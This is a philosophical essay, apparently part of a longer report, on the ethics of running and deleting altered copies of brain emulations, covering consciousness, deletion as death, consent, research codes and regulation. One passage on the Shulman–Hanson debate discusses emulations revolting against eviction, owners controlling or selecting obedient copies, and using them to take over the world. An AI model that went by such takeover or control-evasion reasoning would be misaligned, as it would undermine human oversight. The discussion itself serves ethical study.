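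Testing changes on copies of a brain emulation could be wrong because the copies may suffer while they run, or because deleting them may be killing. Either could be true without the other. A copy that enjoyed its 100 hours could still lose its life when the experimenters delete it, and a miserable copy could lose nothing by being deleted.

### Whether an emulation can suffer

People who think an emulation could suffer usually accept functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what the parts of a system do and not on what they are made of. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes an argument of this kind by Tyler Bancroft. He argues that the brain produces consciousness through the activity of its cells, which obey the laws of physics. A computer can therefore calculate what the cells do as precisely as anyone likes, so we have to take seriously the possibility that the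 calculation is conscious too.

The philosopher John Searle disputed the last step in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. He also considered a program that copies a brain neuron by neuron. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in water pipes connected like the synapses of a Chinese speaker, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that we should not expect a computer simulation of a mind to have a mind, just as we do not expect a simulated storm to make us wet.

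The usual reply to Searle is that simulating something sometimes produces the real thing and sometimes doesn't. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. The disagreement is about whether simulated pain is real pain, and Searle's examples don't settle that.

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post about a large survey of academic philosophers, reports that 67% agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, while 18% said that it does. But someone can deny that a rule book understands Chinese and still think that a working model of a brain would feel pain. In the same survey, 43% of philosophers at a group of mostly leading departments thought some future AI systems would be conscious.

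Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a different reason for doubt. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a single whole. Each neuron in a brain exchanges signals with thousands of others, but each transistor in an ordinary computer affects only a few others, whatever program is running. The theory therefore implies that an emulation on ordinary chips would talk and act like a person but feel almost nothing, while the same emulation on chips wired like a brain might be fully conscious. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, and an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 contradicted some of its predictions and some of a rival theory's.

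Chomanski also describes Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a conscious emulation would need to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation expect, and perhaps no program would be enough.

Chalmers argues for the other side with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that send exactly the same signals. The person keeps behaving normally and saying they feel fine. If their experience disappeared along the way, either it vanished when a single neuron was replaced or it faded gradually while they sincerely reported no change. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. The second is easier to accept given that the replacements guarantee the same reports whatever happens to the experience. Still, it would be strange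 for someone to be that wrong about their own mind, and the argument gives functionalism real support. It applies less directly to a program on ordinary chips, which has no separate part for each neuron.

Experiments may never settle whether emulations feel anything. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an upload "must act just as if it feels", since it must act like the original brain. Sandberg is more hopeful. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests building a human emulation and asking whether it is conscious and in pain. But an accurate emulation of someone who would say yes has to say yes, whether or not it feels anything, so its answer would be better evidence that it is accurate than that it is conscious.

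### Caution without an answer

Because nobody can prove whether an emulation has the same mental properties as the original, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that people should assume it "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a living mouse, and an emulated person the same as a living person. People would drop the assumption if they found good evidence against it.

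Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) similarly argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on how much moral consideration someone deserves. On this view, if an emulation has the same psychology as a person, it makes no moral difference that it runs on silicon. Searle could accept this and still deny that any emulation has a psychology, so the uncertainty about consciousness remains.

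Recent work on other doubtful cases also recommends caution. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence leaves a realistic possibility that it can feel. He argues that people should then take precautions in proportion to the risk. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies should take a similar approach. Birch warns that language models can imitate the signs of feeling without having any feelings, because they learn from human writing. This is less of a problem for an emulation, which would complain of pain because a model of the original's pain circuits was active. The case for caution is therefore stronger for emulations than for language models, at least if the emulations are accurate.

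Sandberg's principle is easiest to apply to an unaltered copy. Some of a variant's mental properties differ from the original's, and the experimenters may not know which. The closest human comparison is someone with an unfamiliar brain injury. Doctors don't assume that such a patient feels less than other people, and experimenters have no better reason to assume that a variant does. It might even feel more, because a blind change could make pain or fear stronger than any healthy brain can produce.

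A badly damaged variant might also be unable to report what it felt. Chomanski discusses several philosophers who fear that researchers will accidentally create artificial suffering and not notice. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, compares the first conscious machines to human infants with severe mental disabilities. Gizmodo quotes him as adding that these machines would experience their own deficits and have no representatives on any ethics committee. The risk of suffering would be easier to recognize in an emulation's variants than in most machines, because the experimenters would know that the original could suffer and that they had damaged its copies.

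Impaired variants don't necessarily suffer, though. A variant that loses ten points on a test may not mind, and some changes might make a variant slow but cheerful. The amount of suffering depends on how many variants are in distress, which nobody knows. If 1% were, a full search would produce about 11 years of distress, spread over 1,000 copies. If half were, it would produce about 570 years, and even someone who thought emulations had only a 10% chance of being conscious would have to expect 57 years of distress on average. These percentages are invented, but they show that doubts about consciousness don't make the problem small when the search is this large.

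Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Experimenters could reduce the suffering of human variants in the same way, as long as they did the same for the otherwise unchanged copies used for comparison. But a variant taking tests in a simulated room has few sources of physical pain. It is more likely to suffer confusion, panic or despair, and a change that prevented all of these would probably affect the abilities being tested.

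Stopping the worst variants early would help more. In the earlier example, where 900 of every 1,000 variants are plainly broken after an hour, it would cut the time that broken variants spend running from about 1,030 years to about 10. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests adapting the rules that limit pain and distress in laboratory animals, and early stopping would fit those rules well. It would also save money, so it would serve both the owners and the variants. Their interests conflict over long tests, which catch delayed harm but would also make variants live through it.

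An emulation may be harmed even if it doesn't suffer. It depends completely on whoever controls its hardware, who can erase it, alter it or withhold whatever it needs, and Chomanski thinks this dependence is bad for it even if nobody abuses the power. Small children depend on adults in a similar way but grow out of it, whereas an emulation with an adult's mind might not. A variant is an extreme case, because the experimenters have already altered its mind.

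### Deletion as death or as forgetting

The simplest view is that each copy becomes a separate person once its experiences differ from everyone else's, and that deleting it kills that person. If only the winner of each round survives, a search kills 99,900 people. If the experimenters start the next round from the winner's state before its test, perhaps so that it has had no practice, they also delete the winner that took the test.

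Hanson takes a milder view and compares deletion to forgetting a drunken party. A copy that diverged 100 hours ago has nearly everything in common with the saved original, because if the original was 35, those hours are only about 0.03% of the copy's remembered life. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of someone's experience and identity. An emulation that is destroyed and restored from a backup loses only the time since the backup, which he calls a partial death.

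If selection favours emulations that see deletion in this way, as Hanson expected, most of them might come to agree with him. Their agreement would not be good evidence that he was right, since the view would have spread because selection favoured it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of something like it. He argued that what matters in survival is what he called Relation R, rather than strict identity. As Shulman explains, this relation consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, and overlapping chains of them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered a case very close to deletion. Some sleeping pills make people forget the last part of the evening. If someone takes one and stays awake for a while, the person who wakes up the next day will continue from an earlier point in the evening, with no memory of what came after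 it. People who take these pills don't usually think they are about to die. Parfit thought that someone about to die should take a similar attitude if an almost exact copy of them will live on.

The comparison is imperfect because the person who takes the pill wakes up with the same body and brain, and has lost only some memories. When the experimenters delete a variant, nothing continues from it, and the next copy starts from a state saved before the variant existed. Parfit would say that the body and brain don't matter in themselves, but someone who disagrees will find the pill much less like deletion.

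Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing, like a novel, which can have many copies. Burning one copy of a novel doesn't destroy the novel, so on this view deleting one of many identical emulations destroys no one. He also notes that the leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, not an abstract one. If they are right, each emulation has its own mind, and deleting the emulation destroys that mind.

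Philosophers are divided on the closest questions they have been asked. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) reported a 2009 survey that included a question about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. According to Shulman, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. In the 2020 survey, which covered many more departments, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. For mind uploading, 27% in that survey chose survival and 54% chose death.

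These answers are weaker evidence about deletion than they seem. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* describes uploading as replacing a brain with a digital emulation, so the question is whether the original person survives. A philosopher might answer "death" because they think emulations feel nothing, in which case deleting one kills nobody. Another might give the same answer because they think the emulation is a new person, in which case deleting it may well be killing. Shulman adds that the 2009 question was about someone's future self, whereas failed variants are more like siblings of the copies that survive.

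### Where the comparison with forgetting fails

The comparison gets weaker as the test gets longer. Losing four days is like a bad night out, but if the original was 35, a variant watched for ten subjective years has lived more than a fifth of its life since the copying. After 40 years of watching for something like Huntington's disease, that share is more than half, and the variant will have friends, skills and plans that no other copy has. Relation R comes in degrees, so Parfit's view implies that deletion gets worse with time, without requiring an exact moment at which it becomes death. The long tests that best protect later copies from hidden harm are therefore also the hardest to end without harming the variant.

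The comparison with forgetting also gets weaker when the change is large. Someone who forgets a party wakes up with the same character, but the saved original may not have the variant's character. Suppose a change makes a variant calm where the original was anxious, and the variant prefers its new self. Restoring the original brings back the variant's memories from before the copying, but not the person the variant had become. In Goldwater's terms, the variant is a new edition, and it might be the only copy. The comparison is poorest for the changes that interest the experimenters most, because those changes alter the mind most.

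Forgetting does not excuse suffering either. A surgeon who operated using a drug that stopped the patient from forming memories but did nothing for the pain would still have done something terrible. Similarly, 100 hours of terror are bad for a variant even if deletion is no worse than the memory loss from a drunken night. Deletion does end the suffering, so it might be the kindest choice for a variant in constant distress. Someone who regards all deletion as killing would have to decide whether to keep that variant running.

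Even an otherwise healthy variant might suffer because it knows what happens to variants that fail. If it believes it is about to die, its last hours may be frightening whether or not it is right.

### The argument over eviction

In 2008, Shulman and Hanson argued about deletion on a larger scale in Hanson's economy of emulations. Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted the exchange. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all trained in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay the rent on their hardware, so its owner will evict them. Shulman called this "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions" and asked why they would accept eviction when they could turn to politics or violence. Most other emulations would expect the same fate, so the Alices would easily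 find allies.

He concluded that Hanson's economy would need very strong control over emulations, by force or by shaping their motives. He argued that anyone with that much control could also use an obedient population of emulations to take over the world.

Hanson replied that people with ordinary personalities have accepted terrible things in poor societies, most of them not totalitarian, including mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. He thought modern people regard death with horror partly because their wealth allows it. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could introduce new versions gradually, train each family of copies for several jobs so that no single change ended the whole family, or let other copies of the same person make the decision to evict. They could also choose emulations that had never rebelled, even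 in simulated tests. Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but took this as support for his claim about control.

Hanson's examples are good evidence that people can learn to live with mass death, but not that it is acceptable, and many of the victims had no choice. His list makes the moral problem worse in one respect, because an owner who selects emulations that don't rebel may get workers who accept deletion whether or not it harms them. Shulman's argument is mostly about power, and it has less force for failed variants than for the Alices, because a few hundred isolated and confused copies, each a few days old, could hardly organise a revolt. They would be easier to delete safely, but that doesn't affect whether anyone should delete them.

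Hanson also argued that people who don't yet exist would, if they could bargain, prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. The variants would never have existed without the search, so a variant that has four good days before being deleted has arguably gained something. But this argument doesn't apply to a variant whose whole existence is distress. Creating someone also doesn't normally give the creator a right to end their life, just as parents have no such right over a child who wouldn't exist without them.

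### Storing the failures

The experimenters could save each failed variant after its test instead of deleting it. The variant would experience nothing in storage, and somebody could run it again later. This answers the part of the objection that depends on deletion being irreversible.

Keeping every variant would probably be affordable. With 170 trillion synapses and about six bytes for each, a variant takes up roughly a petabyte. If disks cost $20 a terabyte, storing one variant costs $20,000 and storing all 100,000 costs about $2 billion, plus replacements as the disks wear out. At the earlier estimate of $4 billion a round, the search would cost $400 billion. The bytes per synapse and the price of disks are assumptions, but storage would have to be far more expensive to change the conclusion.

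Saving only a variant's starting state takes almost no storage, because the experimenters can rebuild it from the original and a list of the changes. This would preserve everything about the variant except its experiences. That might satisfy someone who thinks the forgetting view fails only when a change creates a new person, but not someone who thinks the tested copy was a person in its own right.

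If nobody ever runs a stored variant again, storage differs from deletion only in that someone could have revived the variant. The value of that possibility depends on how likely a revival is and what kind of life would follow. An impaired variant would need a repair to have a good life. This may be easier than treating a brain injury, since the experimenters know exactly what they changed and could reverse it without erasing the memories of the test. The repair might not work after a long test, because the variant's synapses would have adapted to the altered brain. It is also unclear whether the revived copy would want to remember the time before the repair.

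Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. Researchers might have no right to switch these emulations off, and it is uncertain whether they could store them while trying to make a better version.

Hanson suggested a more generous arrangement for evicted workers, who might retire to a cheap virtual world that runs slowly, perhaps forever. For the variants of a search, hardware prices would have to fall a long way before retirement became a realistic alternative to storage. If all 100,000 variants took turns on the hardware for one emulation, each would run for about five minutes a year, and at $40,000 an hour the hardware would cost $350 million a year. Giving each variant about 88 hours a year would take the hardware for 1,000 emulations and cost $350 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole search.

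Hanson also expected societies that avoided such guarantees to have a large competitive advantage, so a promise to revive the variants might not last. Storing the variants also exposes them to theft, which deletion would prevent. A thief who copied the archive could run 100,000 damaged people under any conditions the thief chose.

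## Consent, and the rules under which such experiments might be allowed

Suppose the person who supplied the brain scan agrees to the whole search: 1,000 altered copies in every round, 100 hours of tests for each, and storage afterwards for those that fail. Every variant will start out remembering that it agreed. The experimenters might be wrong to conclude from this that nobody is taking part unwillingly, because the person who agreed was healthy and the variant may not be.

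### Agreeing for a copy

The original's consent counts most when nobody alters the copy's brain. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, an essay about societies of emulations, imagines someone who makes a copy to try out several years of meditation. The copy might cooperate because it shares the goal, because it will get a pleasant retirement in return, or because it sees itself and the original as one person. The original can also predict the copy's answer fairly well by asking itself the same question, since they have the same mind at the moment of copying. A copy that tests a new way of learning mathematics would be in much the same position.

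Even then, people may agree too easily because they imagine themselves as the original, who goes home unchanged. If the original stays out of a round with 1,000 variants, 1,000 of the 1,001 who remember agreeing will be variants. The experimenters could wake an unaltered copy, tell it that it is one of those they are about to change, and ask again. If it still agrees, they could save its state and make all the variants from it. The variants would then remember agreeing when they knew the change would happen to them.

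An owner could abuse this procedure by rewording the question and resetting the copy whenever it refuses. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting a yes, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of getting at least one, and all 1,000 variants will then remember agreeing. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative principles for sharing the world with conscious software, warns that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses that all the copies share. An independent interviewer could make this abuse harder by recording every attempt, asking perhaps 100 copies, and requiring most of them to agree.

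The argument against relying on this consent is that it is given before the change. The variant bears the harm, and it may no longer care about the project or be too confused to judge whether to continue. Bostrom and Shulman think informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as an adult human, particularly when someone has engineered the consent.

### The parallel with dementia

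Philosophers and lawyers have argued over a similar case since the 1990s. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. Her memory was very poor, but she seemed one of the happiest people he had met. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that Margo, while she was well, had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. The dispute is over whether doctors should let her die if she then caught pneumonia.

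Dworkin thought they should. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoyment and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what someone thinks makes their life good as a whole. Margo could no longer form critical interests, so he argued that doctors should follow the wishes she had formed when she could. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that their interests may change as the illness develops. Dresser argued that if a patient enjoys her life, doctors should protect the interests she has now. She also took seriously Parfit's suggestion that such a patient might be, in effect, a different person from the one who signed.

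Even Dworkin's view gives the original little authority over a variant. His argument covers only people who can no longer run their lives by their own values. A variant that has lost ten points on an IQ-like scale can still do so, and if it asks to stop, its present wish should prevail. The original's instructions would matter more for a variant too damaged to have such wishes. Even then, the original has a weaker claim than Margo to decide how the life in question should end, because Margo's last years would affect the character of her only life, while the original's life goes on whatever happens to the variant. Margo also asked doctors to leave her alone, whereas the volunteer asks experimenters to do something harmful for other people's benefit.

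Dresser's point about ignorance applies more strongly to blind changes. Doctors can introduce someone to people who have dementia, but nobody has lived with a change that experimenters have just made up. Experimenters could at most tell a volunteer the odds from earlier batches, and the first volunteer would not have even those. Consent in advance might therefore be enough to start an experiment, but it is hard to see how it could justify continuing while the variant protests.

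### Whether a variant could complain

Another defence of these experiments does not rely on consent. It holds that the variant has lost nothing, because without the experiment it would never have existed. This argument raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Provided the first child's life is worth living, her choice was not worse for that child, yet it still seems wrong. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a harsher case in 1982, in which a couple conceive a child only because a rich man will pay them $50,000 for a slave. The child may be glad to be alive, but few people would say this excuses the couple.

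Hanson used a similar idea when he said that possible people would accept a chance at a short life. In the exchange that followed *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), his essay on an economy of emulations, Shulman answered that people who do not exist can't take part in a bargain. Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes had already disagreed about this in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so limits on copying would not violate the rights of copies that were never made. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, and that policy should take this into account.

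Experimenters cannot use both the original's consent and the non-identity defence, because the first depends on the variant being the same person as the original and the second on its being a new person. If they are the same person, the original's agreement may bind the variant, but then the variant existed before the experiment and the change can make it worse off. A new person may owe its existence to the experiment, but it never agreed to take part.

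The non-identity defence is odd even on its own. If the experimenters start a copy, let it run for one second and then alter it, they have plainly done something to someone who already existed. If they edit the file before starting it, the defence implies that they have harmed nobody, yet one second of running time seems far too little to make that difference.

Parfit suggested comparing outcomes rather than looking for a victim. On his view, if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. An experimenter who could get the same result from 1,000 mildly altered variants or 1,000 badly damaged ones therefore has a reason to choose the mildly altered ones, even though the two groups would be different people. Bostrom and Shulman go further, saying that people should try not to create a mind that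 is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created, because its maker might have designed it to approve.

### What the research codes require

The Nuremberg Code was part of the 1947 verdict on doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. Both were meant for research on human beings, but much of what they require would make sense for emulations.

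The Nuremberg Code lets participants end an experiment when continuing seems impossible to them. Variants could have the same right, but they would also need a way to continue existing after they leave. A patient who leaves a trial returns to ordinary life, but a variant that believes stopping means deletion may be too frightened to ask. The experimenters could offer to store it, reverse the change, or keep running it at a slow speed. Doing this only for the few that asked to stop would cost far less than doing it for every failed variant.

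The Code also requires earlier work on animals, and risks no greater than the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies. The second requirement would allow more risk in a search for a cure for dementia than in a search for a way to make accountants 1% more productive. The Declaration of Helsinki adds review by an independent committee, and compensation and treatment for participants harmed by the research.

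Other requirements are hard for these experiments to meet. The Code's first rule requires the participant's consent, which a variant cannot give before it exists. Another rule forbids experiments that researchers have reason to think will cause death or disabling injury, and in a blind search at full strength they would expect most variants to turn out worse. The Code also says that an experiment must not be "random and unnecessary in nature". The judges meant pointless experiments. A blind change can have a point, but its defenders would have to show that they could not learn the same thing in a less harmful way.

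The judges allowed one possible exception to the rule about death and injury, for experiments in which the doctors themselves also take part. The exception makes sense because a doctor who shares the danger has a reason to be careful. Someone who runs the search on their own copies might claim it, but the original person shares none of the danger to the copies.

The closest match for a badly impaired variant is the Declaration of Helsinki's rule for people who cannot consent. A representative decides for them, taking account of their known values, and researchers may include them only if the study is likely to benefit them or involves minimal risk and burden. Researchers should also respect any refusal they can express. For a variant, the representative could be an untouched copy of the original, who would know those values better than any relative. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest having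 an earlier saved state watch the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. However, such a guardian would judge the variant by the original's standards and might be horrified by one that was slow but content, as the younger Margo might have been by her later self. It would therefore be safer to let either of them stop a run, even if the other wants it to continue.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that some points in Bostrom and Shulman's list are too conservative and too anthropomorphic. The same could be true of any rule that treats a variant as a patient in a trial. But a variant begins as a copy of a human being, so human rules are a more natural starting point for it than for most software.

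### A protocol, and the search it would allow

Experimenters who took these codes seriously would start with animals. A mouse has about 1/1,200 as many neurons as a person. If computing needs rise in proportion, testing 100,000 changes in emulated mice for 100 hours each would take about 8% as much computing as a human round. In the running example, blind changes lower human ability by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the effects in mice and in people had a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented and probably optimistic figure. The 1,000 changes that did best in mice would then lower human ability by only about 3 points on average, and the best of them, picked out by a perfect test in people, would raise it by about 11. The best of 1,000 unscreened changes would raise it by about 6.

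That would make the animal stage good for both the search and the variants. However, testing on mice can't show whether a change helps someone prove theorems, so the correlation might be close to zero for higher abilities. The stage would also exclude changes with no counterpart in mice, such as edits to single synapses. And under Sandberg's principle, the emulated mice deserve the same protection as living ones. Tests on isolated brain regions would raise fewer concerns but show even less about thinking.

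The next rule would be to keep changes small. In Fisher's model, halving the size of a change halves the spread of its effects but cuts the average harm to a quarter. The table applies this to 1,000 variants, using 100-hour tests.

| Size of change | Average loss | Variants that lose more than 10 points | True gain of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 points | 500 | 6.1 points |
| Half | 2.5 | about 1 | 5.4 |
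| A quarter | 0.6 | none | 3.1 |
| A tenth | 0.1 | none | 1.0 |

Halving the size of the changes would prevent nearly all cases of severe impairment and reduce the gain by only about a tenth. These figures assume that effects are normally distributed, and severe impairment might be more common in real brains. Still, anyone who wanted large blind changes would have to explain why smaller ones wouldn't do. Helsinki's limit of minimal risk might allow only the bottom row, where a round gains about one point instead of six. The limit would also rule out the fastest kind of evolution strategy, in which nearly every variant does much worse than the original.

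A distress limit would protect variants that could not ask to stop. The experimenters could record activity in the original's fear and pain circuits during an unpleasant experience it was willing to go through, and have the computer pause any variant whose activity in those circuits stayed above that level. A paused emulation experiences nothing, so the reviewers could take weeks to decide what to do. But a change might alter how this activity relates to feeling, so the experimenters would also need to look for signs of distress in the variant's behaviour.

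Such a limit would only slightly reduce the expected gain from choosing the best of 1,000 variants. The gain would fall by less than 0.1 points if the limit removed 5% of the variants at random, and by about one point if it removed half. It would fall further if the helpful changes were often the distressing ones. The limit, like the right to stop, would also favour variants that put up with more. Owners could check for this by giving copies of the winner and of the untouched original the same tedious task and comparing how often they asked to stop.

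Storing every failure would add about 0.5% to the cost of the search. Guardians would be more expensive. One untouched copy watching ten variants would add 10% to the computing and spend 100 hours looking at damaged versions of itself, so researchers would have to ask for its consent too.

The main drawback of independent review would be delay. If a human committee spent a week on each round, 100 rounds would take almost two years to review, but only 83 days to test at five times human speed. A committee of emulations could keep up, but it would not be independent if all its members were copies of the person who wanted the search to go ahead.

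### Who would volunteer

The experimenters might need only one volunteer, whose attitudes would then appear in every copy. It therefore matters a great deal if, as suggested earlier, people who aren't troubled by making broken copies of themselves tend to be incautious. If early scanning destroyed the brain, the volunteer would also have to accept that risk, which would put off more of the cautious people.

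The effect could be large even if willingness and caution were only weakly linked. If the correlation were −0.3 (an invented figure) and volunteers came from the most willing 1% of people, the average volunteer would be about 0.8 standard deviations less cautious than the population average, and so less cautious than about 79% of people.

Not all volunteers would be careless, though. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country and might be ready to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies carried on her projects. Someone else might volunteer because they believe that deletion is no worse than forgetting. People keen on uploading also often worry about the safety of advanced AI, which might make some of them more careful. If researchers scanned brains that people had arranged to have frozen at death, they would not need volunteers willing to risk an early death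 in the scanner.

Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant person could copy themselves until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, if employers wanted such workers. A search could make this worse, because each winning copy becomes the next original and has to agree to the next round, so the most agreeable winners would be the easiest to continue with. It would help to ask copies of the first original for consent as well, and to choose someone who can say in advance what would make them stop.

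### Rules under competition

Any of these rules would be hard to enforce against owners who experiment on themselves. In their debate, Hanson gave Hughes the example of John Smith, an upload who needs 10,000 workers. By law each costs $100 a year, but the hardware costs only $1, so he could save $990,000 a year by secretly making copies of himself, who would presumably not complain. Hanson concluded that inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and that some form of global governance would be needed to stop the work moving elsewhere. Hughes agreed about global governance, and hoped that technology would make enforcement cheaper, as speed cameras have on roads, and that voters would decide how much surveillance to accept.

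As Shulman argued, a country that banned the search might drop the ban to avoid falling behind its rivals. A gap would open quickly if, as he thought possible, an economy run by emulations doubled every few weeks. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other takes 10% longer because of its restrictions. After a year, the first will be more than twice as large as the second. If the first grew by 3% a year instead, and the second still took 10% longer to double, the same gap would take about three centuries to open. The economist James Miller, writing in the same series of exchanges as *Emulations Go Foom*, compared the choice facing the American and Chinese militaries to a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone went slowly, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did.

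Hanson objected that they were treating an ordinary cost-saving technology as if it were a weapon. He argued that countries often adopt cheaper methods without fighting over them, and that expecting total war can help cause one. Shulman answered that the choice was between treaties backed by inspection and trusting the motives of whoever was ahead, and he preferred treaties. He suggested inspection teams of copies from each side. They could send only short public messages, and their owners would regularly return them to an earlier saved state so that they took no secrets home. Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector that works the same way and whose code all parties could read. These inspectors would lose some memories as part of the job, but unlike variants, they could consent to this with their minds intact.

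The argument from rivalry is strongest once emulations are cheap. While they cost as much as the first ones would, a country that banned the search would lose little, and nobody could hide a round that used half the world's AI chips. As hardware improved, a ban would mean giving up more, and rounds would be easier to hide. Governments would therefore find it easiest to agree on rules before the search was worth much to anyone.
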